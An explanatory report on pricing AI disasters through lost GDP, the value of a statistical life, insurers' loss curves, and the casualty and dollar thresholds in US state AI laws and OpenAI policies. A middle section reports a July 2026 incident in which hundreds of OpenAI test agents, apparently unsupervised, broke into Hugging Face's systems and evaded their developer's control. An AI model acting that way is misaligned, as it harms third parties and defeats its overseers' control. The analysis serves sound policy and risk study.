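# Pricing AI disasters: GDP losses, the value of a statistical life and insurance loss curves

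## Three ways to price a disaster

Governments and companies measure the cost of a disaster in different ways, depending on what they need to know. Economists count the output that a country fails to produce, which helps a finance ministry estimate how far tax revenue will fall. Regulators multiply the number of deaths by an official "value of a statistical life" to judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Insurers estimate how likely losses of each size are in any one year, so that they can set premiums and decide how much to keep in reserve. Writers on accidents and attacks involving artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed all three methods, sometimes for events much larger than those the data came from.

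### Lost output

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the goods and services a country produces in a given period, usually a year. The same disaster can yield several different GDP figures. Suppose an economy produces $100 billion this year and forecasters expect it to grow by 2% a year, but a disaster cuts next year's output to $97 billion. Output has fallen by $3 billion, a growth rate of −3%. Without the disaster, the economy would have produced $102 billion, so its GDP loss, the shortfall against the path it would otherwise have followed, is $5 billion.

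The total loss depends more on later years than on the first. If output jumps by 7.3% in the second year, the economy is back on its old path and the loss stops at $5 billion. If it merely resumes its old growth of 2% from the lower level, it never catches up. The shortfalls over five years are then $5.0, $5.1, $5.2, $5.3 and $5.4 billion, which add up to about $26 billion. Modellers of extreme events often use this kind of sum, called the five-year GDP at risk. Growth in the third year is 2% in both cases, so that figure can't distinguish them.

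Economists who study rare disasters often assume that the loss is permanent. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) models an economic catastrophe as a permanent drop in consumption, after which growth continues at its earlier rate. A five-year sum then covers only the start of the loss. In the example above, a ministry that discounts future money at 5% a year would value the endless stream of shortfalls at about $167 billion, more than thirty times the first-year loss. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the length of the window and on the forecast of output without the disaster, which nobody can observe. If the forecasters had expected growth of 1% instead of 2%, the first-year loss would have been $4 billion.

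Loss per person is a different measure again, because a disaster can also reduce the population. If 5% of a population dies and output falls by 4%, output per survivor rises by about 1%. The influenza pandemic of 1918–1919 killed a similar share, about 4 to 5% of the people of Europe and the United States, with minimal effect on GDP or survivors' consumption, according to Martin and Pindyck. They therefore treat catastrophes that reduce consumption and catastrophes that kill as two separate types, each with its own probability and distribution of severity.

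GDP also leaves out the property that floods and fires destroy. It measures new production, so a burnt house does not count as a loss, but the work of rebuilding it counts as an addition. A country can suffer great destruction and report decent growth the year after.

### Deaths multiplied by the value of a statistical life

Regulators bring deaths into the account through the value of a statistical life (VSL). In the EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a set of questions and answers for the public, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives the standard example. Take 100,000 people and ask each what he or she would pay to cut the risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Suppose that the average answer is $100. A cut of that size across the group means one fewer expected death, and the group as a whole would pay $100 × 100,000, or $10 million. That is the VSL. In general it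 is a person's willingness to pay (WTP), the most that he or she would give up for a small cut in risk, divided by the size of the cut:

VSL = WTP ÷ reduction in the probability of death

The VSL can also be converted back into the value of reducing a risk of death. At a VSL of $10 million, removing a one-in-a-million risk is worth $10 to the person who bears it, and removing a 1% risk is worth $100,000. The second figure is doubtful, because the value stops being proportional to the risk as risks grow large, and the EPA says its rules typically cut yearly risks by no more than 1 in 1,000. The agency also warns that the VSL is not what anybody would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

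Martin and Pindyck set out the theory behind the ratio. Let *w* be a person's wealth, *p* the probability of death, *u(w)* the person's utility if alive and *v(w)* the utility if dead (from leaving money to heirs, say). Expected utility is (1 − *p*)*u(w)* + *p* *v(w)*. The VSL is the amount of wealth per unit of risk that a person could trade away and feel neither better nor worse off. Setting the change in expected utility to zero gives

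VSL = [*u(w)* − *v(w)*] ÷ [(1 − *p*)*u′(w)* + *p* *v′(w)*]

The numerator is how much better it is to be alive than dead. Dividing by the denominator, the expected benefit of one more dollar, converts this into money. Richer people benefit less from an extra dollar, so the denominator is smaller for them and their VSL is higher. Most estimates put the VSL at 3 to 10 times a person's lifetime income or consumption, with an average of around 7.

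Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) from the choices people make. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 and pays $1,000 more a year. Workers who take it accept a rate of $10 million per statistical death. Studies estimate this wage gap across many workers, while trying to hold education, experience and industry constant. Others use purchases, such as smoke detectors or optional safety equipment in cars, and some ask people in surveys. The estimates vary a good deal with the setting. Among the studies Martin and Pindyck cite, one that used airbag regulations and used-car prices put the median VSL at $9 to 11 million, while another, on the bonuses soldiers accepted for re-enlisting in dangerous occupations, found only $3 to 4 million.

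The EPA's own value of a statistical life comes from studies published between 1974 and 1991, which the agency concedes "may rely on obsolete preferences for risk and income". The EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024), an appendix to its guidelines for economic analysis, lists 26 estimates, 21 from labour markets and 5 from surveys. They run from $1.3 million to $30.2 million in 2022 dollars. The agency fits a probability distribution to them and uses its mean, $10.7 million, with a standard deviation of $7.2 million. The same estimate, at earlier prices, appears as $4.8 million (in 1990 dollars) in the agency's 2000 guidelines and as the $7.4 million (in 2006 dollars) that its website still recommends.

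Other US departments have started from newer reviews, and they raise their figures to account for growth in real incomes as well as inflation. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which has been updated since publication, gives values that rise from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025. For the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), Kearsley's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (2026) gives a central value and a wide range around it.

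| Agency | Current VSL | Price level |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency | $10.7 million | 2022 dollars |
| Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | 2025 dollars |
| Department of Health and Human Services | $14.1 million (range $6.6–21.5 million) | 2025 dollars |

A disaster that killed 1,000 Americans would thus cost about $14 billion at the central HHS value, with a range of $6.6 billion to $21.5 billion. The choice of figure is partly political. In February, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its April 2024 VSL guidance, citing among other reasons the appearance of "improperly inflating benefits", and went back to its previous method.

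These numbers are hard to apply to new kinds of disaster for two reasons. First, each agency gives every death the same value, whatever the victim's age, although HHS also publishes a value per year of life ($611,000 at a 3% discount rate) for analyses that count years. Second, the evidence comes mainly from workers who took risky jobs more or less knowingly. The EPA lists eight characteristics that affect how people perceive a risk, including whether it is voluntary, controllable and familiar, and whether it is ordinary or catastrophic. Studies generally find that voluntariness and control affect what people will pay for safety, but they disagree on how much and even in which direction. A death in a large AI accident would differ from a death on a building site on most of the eight, and nobody knows how to correct for the differences.

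An agency can keep an official VSL but stop using it in some decisions, as the EPA did in January 2026. On 13 January, Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported that the agency would stop calculating the monetary value of lives saved when it set new clean air rules. In its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which accompanied a rule on gas turbines published two days later, the EPA states that it "is no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone" until it has enough confidence in the modelling. PM2.5 means fine particles, 2.5 micrometres across or smaller. The agency will still count tons of emissions, and the guidance on its website, last updated on 26 January, still recommends a VSL of $7.4 million.

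The exception covers particles and ozone, which by the EPA's own account had supplied most, if not all, of the monetized benefits of many air regulations. For the turbine rule, the agency calculates that industry will save between $34 million and $87 million in present value at a 3% discount rate, mainly on fuel, because the rule relaxes the limit for a class of large, efficient turbines. These turbines emit more nitrogen oxides than the ones they would replace, but the agency describes the harm to health only in words and leaves it out of the total.

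The EPA argues that single dollar figures had given the public "a false sense of precision", because it is uncertain how many deaths low concentrations of pollution cause and what value to put on each. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that the agency has published confidence bounds and sensitivity tests for decades, that several scientific panels have reviewed its methods, and that it doesn't apply the same standard to its cost estimates, which are also uncertain. Hubbell has a stake in the matter, since he led the team that built the EPA's benefits software, but the last point doesn't depend on his authority. Leaving an uncertain benefit out of a sum has the same effect as setting it to zero, which is a more extreme estimate than almost any in the old ranges. In Carrier Management (2026), an insurance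 trade publication, the economist Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method of valuing health risks, called the use of a zero value for lives saved "unprecedented". According to a hostile commentary, Mother Jones' *Trump’s EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries foul* (2026), the agency had by August repeated the approach in rules on power plants, wood products and vehicles, and had extended it to nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide.

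The dispute matters for AI because it is mainly about the number of deaths and only secondarily about the value placed on each. Epidemiologists have studied fine particles for decades. If that evidence is too uncertain for a regulator to multiply by a VSL, the same objection applies more strongly to estimates of deaths from future AI systems.

### Losses by yearly probability

Insurers sell cover before anything has happened, so they need to know what they might have to pay in the coming year and how likely each amount is. They use an exceedance-probability curve, a graph that shows the probability that a year's losses will reach or exceed any given amount. As a simple invented example, suppose that only three kinds of event can cause losses, that they are independent, and that each can happen at most once a year.

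| Event | Chance in a year | Loss | Chance × loss | Chance that the year's largest loss is at least this big | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | $1 billion | $0.1 billion | 12.2% | 8 years |
| B | 2% | $10 billion | $0.2 billion | 2.4% | 42 years |
| C | 0.4% | $100 billion | $0.4 billion | 0.4% | 250 years |

The fifth column is the curve. The largest loss of the year reaches $10 billion if B or C happens. The chance that neither happens is 0.98 × 0.996, or 97.6%, so the chance that at least one does is 2.4%. The return period is one divided by that yearly probability. A 1-in-250-year loss can still come next year, or twice in a decade, and the chance of at least one over any thirty years is about 11%.

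The 1-in-100-year loss is the largest amount that losses reach with a probability of at least 1% a year. Losses reach $10 billion in 2.4% of years and $100 billion in only 0.4%, so the 1-in-100-year loss is $10 billion. The 1-in-250-year loss, at 0.4%, is $100 billion. Insurers call such a figure the probable maximum loss (PML). The name is misleading, because the 100-year PML here is a tenth of the largest possible loss. Event C would ruin an insurer with reserves for only the 1-in-100-year loss.

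The average annual loss is the sum of the fourth column, $0.7 billion. An insurer covering all three events would need that much in premiums each year to pay claims in the long run, before its expenses and any return to investors. It would pay nothing in 88% of years, but a single event C would use up 143 years of those premiums. Event C also accounts for more than half of the average, and the insurer is likely to have the least data on it. If its true probability is 0.8% rather than 0.4%, the average annual loss rises to $1.1 billion. If it is 0.39%, the average hardly changes, but the 1-in-250-year loss for a single event drops from $100 billion to $10 billion. The loss at one return period can therefore depend on a difference in probability too small to measure.

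Loss curves for natural disasters rise much less steeply. Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) puts the average annual insured property loss worldwide at $171 billion, the 1-in-100-year loss at $477 billion and the 1-in-250-year loss at $606 billion. Verisk sells risk models to insurers, and its estimates come from 100,000 simulated years. These figures are totals for all the events in a year, whereas the table above gives the largest single event. The 1-in-250-year total is only about three and a half times the average, against 143 times in the invented example, because the world's storms, earthquakes and floods are numerous and mostly do not strike together. Verisk's 1-in-250-year losses for the separate regions add up to $918 billion, about 50% more than the global figure, because the worst year in Asia is seldom also the worst year in North America. Spreading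 risk across regions in this way would not reduce the loss from a failure in software that the whole world uses.

All of Verisk's figures above are insured losses, the part that policies pay. Direct loss is the damage plus the cost of cleaning up. Economic loss also counts the activity that the disaster interrupts, and it includes uninsured losses. Verisk estimates that insurers bear about 38% of economic losses from natural disasters worldwide, which would make the average economic loss more than $450 billion a year, though it cautions that this share is quite uncertain. The share depends mostly on who has bought insurance. Insurers paid less than $100 million of the roughly $12 billion economic loss from the Myanmar earthquake in March 2025. They bore 65% to 70% of the $53 to 65 billion loss from the Los Angeles wildfires two months earlier. Most businesses and people who would suffer from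 an AI failure may well have no policy that covers it, in which case insured losses would be a poor guide to the damage.

None of these loss figures includes the value of lives lost. Floods in central Texas in July 2025 killed more than 130 people and, according to Verisk, caused $1.1 billion of economic loss to homes. At the Department of Transportation's VSL, the deaths come to more than $1.8 billion. A regulator would add the two figures. An insurer would count neither the deaths nor most of the damage to homes, since standard US household policies exclude floods. The losses would hardly show up in US GDP, except perhaps as a little extra construction. But adding GDP loss to economic loss would count some of the harm twice, because both include the interrupted activity and because the value of a ruined factory is largely the value of what it would have produced.

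### Two meanings of catastrophe

The word "catastrophe" causes confusion between insurers and people who write about AI. In insurance it is a technical term for a single event that produces many claims at once, and the threshold is low. The severe thunderstorms that Verisk includes in its catastrophe losses for 2025 averaged $771 million each, and insurers expect many of them every year. Economists usually mean something bigger. Martin and Pindyck's example is a pandemic that could kill more than ten million people in the United States alone.

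Writers on AI risk generally use "catastrophe" for events at or beyond that end of the scale, such as an engineered pandemic, a lasting collapse of essential services or, for some, the end of humanity. An insurer that says it can cover AI catastrophes and a safety researcher who says no one can may both be right, because the losses they have in mind can differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

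## Dollar and death thresholds in AI laws and company policies

Laws in California, New York and Illinois and two OpenAI policies define how large an event must be to count as an AI catastrophe. Each sets a number of people and an amount of money, and an event is large enough if it reaches either. Dividing the money by the number of people gives an implied value of a life. The state laws imply a value fairly close to the official VSL, and one of the OpenAI policies implies a value far above it.

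### Where the lines are

The first of these laws was the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025). It applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A catastrophic risk, in its terms, is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model:

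- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition determines what developers must plan for and report. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. If they fail to publish or follow it, they face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

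The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy California's definition almost word for word. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's memo *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so only California's law is in force. Illinois's requirements to publish a framework and hire an outside auditor start in 2028.

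The threshold of 50 people was a late change, and an earlier draft of SB 53 required more than 100 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, according to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it in June 2025, required 100 or more casualties or at least $1 billion in damage, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a separate bill from the one that became law in Illinois, has the same two numbers. California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set the threshold at "mass casualties" or, for some kinds of event, $500 million in damage. It gave no number for mass casualties, so no value of a life can be calculated from it.

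OpenAI has two thresholds because its two policies have different purposes. It published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. That framework's threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. The older *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safety measures also address many smaller harms. The first version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, used the same dollar threshold but referred only to harm to "many individuals" rather than thousands.

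| Text | Status | People | Money | Money ÷ people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California Legislature | In force | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion, property | $20 million |
| RAISE Act as amended, New York State Senate | From January 2027 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion, property | $20 million |
| SB 315, Illinois General Assembly | From January 2027 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion, property | $20 million |
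| Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI | Company policy | More than 50 dead | $1 billion, property damage or losses | $20 million |
| Preparedness Framework, OpenAI | Company policy | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions, economic damage | About $100 million |
| SB 53, earlier draft | Superseded | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion, money or property | $10 million |
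| RAISE Act as first passed | Superseded | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | "Mass casualties" | $500 million | None |

The $100 million figure is very rough. It comes from dividing $100 billion by 1,000, but "hundreds of billions" and "thousands" could also mean $200 billion and 9,000 people ($22 million per person) or $900 billion and 2,000 people ($450 million per person).

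### Two triggers, no exchange rate

The state laws' figure of $20 million is about 40% above the central HHS value of $14.1 million but within the department's range. The earlier drafts' figure of $10 million is below the central HHS value and close to the EPA's $10.7 million.

The history of the bills suggests that nobody was aiming at these values. California and New York halved the number of casualties and left the $1 billion alone, which doubled the implied value of a life from $10 million to $20 million. If legislators had been pricing lives, they would have had some reason to change the money too. They were deciding which events a law on planning and reporting should cover, including both a pathogen that kills people without damaging property and a cyberattack that damages property without killing anyone. An either-or test covers both without converting deaths into dollars. The threshold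 also doesn't determine what anybody pays, because the penalties are for failing to publish or report. California's largest penalty is a thousandth of the money threshold. New York's amendment cut its maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so a first violation now costs a developer at most $1 million and later ones at most $3 million.

An either-or test also never adds the two kinds of harm together, so it can exclude an incident that costs more than one it includes. An AI incident that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither threshold. At the HHS value the deaths come to $564 million, so the total is about $1.46 billion. An incident that kills 51 people and damages nothing qualifies, at a cost of $719 million, about half as much. Serious injuries make the gap wider, because the three laws count them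 one for one with deaths. If a regulator valued a serious injury at a tenth of a death, an incident with 51 such injuries and no deaths would cost about $72 million and still qualify.

Dividing a dollar threshold by the value of a statistical life is still useful for checking whether it describes an event about as grave as the death threshold beside it. The two roughly match in the state laws, where $1 billion is equivalent to 71 deaths at the HHS value and the death threshold is 50. They don't match in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The smallest sum that fits "hundreds of billions", $200 billion, is equivalent to about 14,000 deaths, whereas 2,000 deaths are equivalent to $28 billion. Under the framework, a disaster that causes only financial losses therefore has to be several times graver than a deadly one to count as severe harm. A cyberattack that killed nobody but did as much property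 damage as the Los Angeles wildfires, $53 to 65 billion, would be more than fifty times California's threshold but at most a third of OpenAI's.

### What counts as damage

All three laws count damage to or loss of property, which they define as "tangible or intangible", so stolen money and destroyed data would probably qualify. If an attack shut down thousands of firms for a week without damaging their systems, most of the economic loss would be lost sales and wages, and it is unclear whether the statutes would count those as a loss of property. The earlier draft of SB 53 referred to damage to "rights in money or property", which sounds broader. OpenAI's phrase "economic damage" is broader still and would presumably include lost sales and wages. The same event could therefore be a $100 million loss under one text and a $10 billion loss under another.

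The laws also exclude falls in share value. Otherwise, the money threshold would mean little for the largest companies, since a company worth $1 trillion loses $1 billion when its shares fall by 0.1%.

The harm must come from a single incident. An earlier version of SB 53 covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The change matters most for fraud. Suppose a model stole $200,000 from each of 10,000 people over a year, for a total of $2 billion. That would plainly be one scheme under the earlier wording, but under the final wording a developer could argue that it was 10,000 incidents, each far below the threshold.

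The causation test is looser, because a model only has to "materially contribute" to the harm. If it helped a terrorist make a pathogen, the deaths could count even though a human released it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, New York's original bill was stricter and required harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. The amended act dropped that test but lets a developer argue that another person or factor was responsible. The list of three kinds of conduct also narrows the definition. If criminals direct a cyberattack themselves and use a model as a tool, the attack seems to fall outside the definition however much it costs, because humans are overseeing it. So does a faulty medical model that leads doctors to harm hundreds of patients by mistake.

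The definitions give no probability for the risk and require only that it be "foreseeable and material". An insurer would ask how likely a $1 billion loss was in a year. In terms of an exceedance-probability curve, the laws set one amount on the horizontal axis and leave the developer to judge the probability of reaching it.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports about 17,600 recorded actions between 9 and 13 July. An early Washington Examiner article, *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026), mentioned two agents. The research institute METR later found that roughly 700 had taken part (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI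 agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*). The number of agents does not affect whether an incident meets a threshold set in dollars and deaths, although the revision made this one look much worse.

The measurable harm was small. According to Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected with tests of hacking skill. Dubach adds that they also reached internal credentials, one database and some source code repositories, and notes that Hugging Face found no unauthorised software changes that had gone out to users. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) reported that the affair was costing OpenAI millions of dollars, much of it for analysing what had happened. The response also took up the time of Hugging Face's teams, who worked around the clock, according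 to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens, the keys that let software log in for them.

Even a generous estimate of the losses is far below the $1 billion threshold. If OpenAI and Hugging Face each spent $10 million, and a million users each lost ten minutes replacing tokens, at $60 an hour, the total would be $30 million, or 3% of the threshold. Most of that is staff time, which may not count as loss of property at all. OpenAI may worry most about the price of its planned stock market listing, which Fortune expects its handling of the affair to affect, but the laws exclude losses of that kind.

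The event seems to fit two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition, because agents carried out a cyberattack, apparently with no human supervising it, and evaded their developer's control. It falls outside the definition only because it did too little harm. Criminal law on hacking is mainly concerned with the act rather than the harm. Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped from the lab. One reason, according to Fortune, is that the law is unclear on whether such agents are entities in their own right or an extension of the company.

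One provision of the state laws could cover a near miss. Developers must report any "critical safety incident", and three of the four types require actual harm, such as a death or a bodily injury. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless it does so in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. Whether the July break-in qualifies depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI or merely got past its controls, and on whether a test of hacking skill counts as a test designed to bring out deception. A developer has 15 days to report in California and will have 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The public will see little of what is reported, since the reports are exempt from public records laws and the states will publish only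 anonymised summaries, the first due from California in January 2027.

### Near misses

A near miss of this kind scores close to zero in dollars and deaths, even if it reveals that a far larger disaster is likely. In an invented example, a developer's staff believe that agents have a 1% chance each year of breaking into another company, and that 1 in 1,000 such break-ins would cause $10 billion of damage. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. Then a break-in happens, and the staff conclude that they should expect one every year. The expected loss rises a hundredfold to $10 million a year, although the recorded loss is close to nothing. This is one reason some legal scholars want courts to award damages for near misses.

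The low score is somewhat informative, because the agents had the chance to do great harm and did little. However, Dubach warns that the absence of a tampered release does not prove that the agents lacked the access to make one, and a single harmless outcome is weak evidence of how often such break-ins end badly. If 1 in 10 caused a disaster, the first would still be harmless 90% of the time, and if 1 in 1,000 did, 99.9% of the time. One harmless break-in is therefore almost equally likely at either rate, but the expected losses differ by a factor of a hundred. Fortune reports that by 28 July OpenAI had found four other services that its agents had breached. Even if all five break-ins were harmless and independent, a disaster rate of 1 in 10 would produce such a run 59% of the time. They were not independent, since they arose from the same incident, so they are even weaker evidence against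 a high disaster rate.

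## Insurers' loss curves for AI failures

California's definition of a catastrophic risk leaves the developer to judge how likely the harm is, but an insurer has to quantify that likelihood before it can set a premium. For hurricanes and earthquakes, insurers get the number from a catastrophe model, a computer simulation of thousands of years of disasters. For AI failures, the main attempts so far have produced lists of possible events but no loss curve.

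### How a catastrophe model produces a curve

Hurricane modellers use the historical record to work out how many storms reach land in a typical year, where they land, and how strong and fast they are. They then generate a catalogue of artificial storms with the same statistical pattern and assign them at random to simulated years, so some years get no storm and others get three or four.

The next input is exposure, a list of everything the insurer covers. It gives each building's location, construction type, age and rebuilding cost. The model calculates the wind speed at each building in each storm, and a vulnerability function converts that speed into damage as a share of the building's value. Engineers derive these functions from wind-tunnel tests and past claims. In an invented example, a wooden house that would cost $400,000 to rebuild loses 2% of its value ($8,000) in a wind of 90 miles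 an hour and 25% ($100,000) at 130.

The model then applies the terms of each policy to calculate how much of that damage the insurer pays for. If the owner bears the first $10,000 and the policy pays no more than $80,000, the insurer pays nothing after the weaker storm and $80,000 after the stronger one.

The software repeats this for every building and every storm, adds up the payments in each simulated year and sorts the years from worst to best. With 100,000 simulated years, the number Verisk uses, the 400th-worst year gives the 1-in-250-year loss and the 1,000th-worst gives the 1-in-100-year loss. The average annual loss is the mean of the losses in all the years.

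Changes in the list of exposures can change the estimated losses even when the weather stays the same. Verisk raised its estimate of the world's average annual insured loss by $19 billion this year, although no hurricane had made landfall in the United States in 2025. The value of property in the countries it models has grown by about 7% a year since 2021, and the cost of rebuilding American homes by about 5%.

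Simulating 100,000 years of storms reduces the noise from random draws, but it adds no evidence about how often storms happen. If the modellers have underestimated storm frequency by half, the error affects every simulated year. The same software could produce a smooth loss curve from guesses about AI failures, but the curve would be no more reliable than the guesses.

### What is missing for AI

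| Input | Hurricanes | AI failures |
|---|---|---|
| Event catalogue | More than a century of recorded storms | A few years of incidents, many involving models that developers have since replaced |
| Exposure | Location, construction and rebuilding cost of each building | Often only the fact that a company uses a certain model |
| Vulnerability | Wind-tunnel tests and decades of claims | Few claims, and damage that depends on each company's safeguards |
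| Policy terms | Standard wording with a long history of claims | Mostly policies that don't mention AI |

The event catalogue is the hardest input to fill. Past storms are evidence about future ones because the physics stays the same, but AI systems are changing quickly. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that the length of task AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, and they expect insurers' statistical models to lag permanently behind. Contributors to the report include staff of insurers, brokers, universities and AI companies, and the lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up. Deliberate attacks are even harder to catalogue, because attackers choose their targets and adapt to defences.

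Trout and colleagues tried to measure how often AI systems fail by building one index of AI incidents and another of AI usage for 2023 to 2025. Each year, incidents roughly doubled and usage grew about 4.5-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. They warn that the data are too noisy, and cover too short a time, for strong conclusions. The trend gives insurers little reassurance anyway, because total incidents still rose and the worst cases became more serious, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

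Insurers have trouble measuring a company's exposure to AI failures from outside. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a 2026 paper from the risk-modelling company CyberCube, write that a scan of a company's systems can show that it uses the model Claude but can't easily show what for. The insurer would also need to know which other systems the model can reach, who set it up, and whether it replaces staff or helps them. The insurer can ask in a questionnaire, but the answers go out of date quickly, and Laux and colleagues expect even well-meant ones to be wrong or incomplete. Surveys cited by Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers are too trusting. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

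Two companies with the same model can also suffer very different damage from the same fault. If the fault makes an agent invent invoices, a company where an employee approves each payment loses some staff time, while one that lets the agent pay directly might lose millions. No standard function converts a type of AI error into a loss the way a function converts wind speed into damage.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to use tests to make up for the lack of past claims. An insurer could measure how often a customer's AI agent gives wrong answers or follows malicious instructions, and use the scores to set the premium. That could work reasonably well for frequent, small errors in a single company. But an insurer can learn little from the scores about how often the same fault will hit thousands of companies at once, which is the part of the loss curve that matters most for a catastrophe.

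### Attempts to build the inputs

CyberCube sells a catalogue of cyber catastrophes, and Laux and colleagues first asked whether AI would fit into it. Each event has four components: an attacker, a method, a shared technology whose failure spreads the loss, and an impact. Insurers call the shared technology a single point of failure. AI fits as a method, for example when criminals use it to write more convincing emails, and as a shared technology. It doesn't fit when the AI system itself does the harm, since a model can output a false claim while working as designed, with no attacker involved. Laux and colleagues therefore sort AI losses into six families of events.

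| Event family | What goes wrong | Example given by Laux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | The way a model is built or used breaks the law | $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books used to train Claude |
| Output generation failure | A human acts on a model's bad information | Deloitte's partial refund for a A$440,000 report with invented citations |
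| Automated decision failure | An AI system takes a harmful decision itself | The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face |
| AI physical perils | A decision injures people or damages property | $243 million award against Tesla over a fatal crash |
| Adversarial exploitation | People use AI to attack or deceive, or attack the AI itself | $25.6 million transferred by an employee of the engineering firm Arup after a deepfake video call |
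| Supply chain and dependency failure | A shared model or its infrastructure fails or becomes unavailable | Withdrawal of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 |

The list gives insurers a common vocabulary and a way to check their policies. Laux and colleagues set its six families against 11 types of insurance, so that a company can mark each combination as covered, excluded or unclear. But the list doesn't include frequencies, and its dollar amounts come from claims involving single companies. It has no dollar amount for the supply chain family, which Laux and colleagues call one of the most likely to affect many organisations at once.

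Trout and colleagues want modelling firms, universities and regulators to write scenarios that state what the event is, how the loss spreads from one policy to another, the probable maximum loss (PML), and the 1-in-100-year or 1-in-250-year loss. They cite as an example to follow the cyberattack scenarios that Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have produced. But even a detailed scenario gives only the size of the loss. To call it a 1-in-250-year loss, someone has to judge its probability, and for an event that has never happened this means asking experts.

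Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) rated generative AI against nine criteria that Baruch Berliner developed for deciding whether private insurers can take on a risk. Their report, *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, was published by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank. Five of the criteria are actuarial and cover whether losses are random, the maximum possible loss, the average loss, how often losses occur, and whether the customer knows much more than the insurer. The other four concern premiums, limits, public policy and the law. Generative AI rated worst on maximum possible loss, average loss and the customer's advantage in information, although Jia and colleagues describe the ratings as subjective and open to debate.

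Their survey of 600 people who help choose corporate insurance in six countries gives some evidence for the last of these problems. More than 90% saw a need for AI cover, and demand was higher among companies that used generative AI heavily or had already suffered severe failures. If the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy, a premium based on the average company will be too low.

### The CrowdStrike outage as a calibration point

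In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. The outage had nothing to do with AI, as Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* notes, but it is a useful comparison because it shows how much one supplier's mistake can cost when thousands of companies depend on its product.

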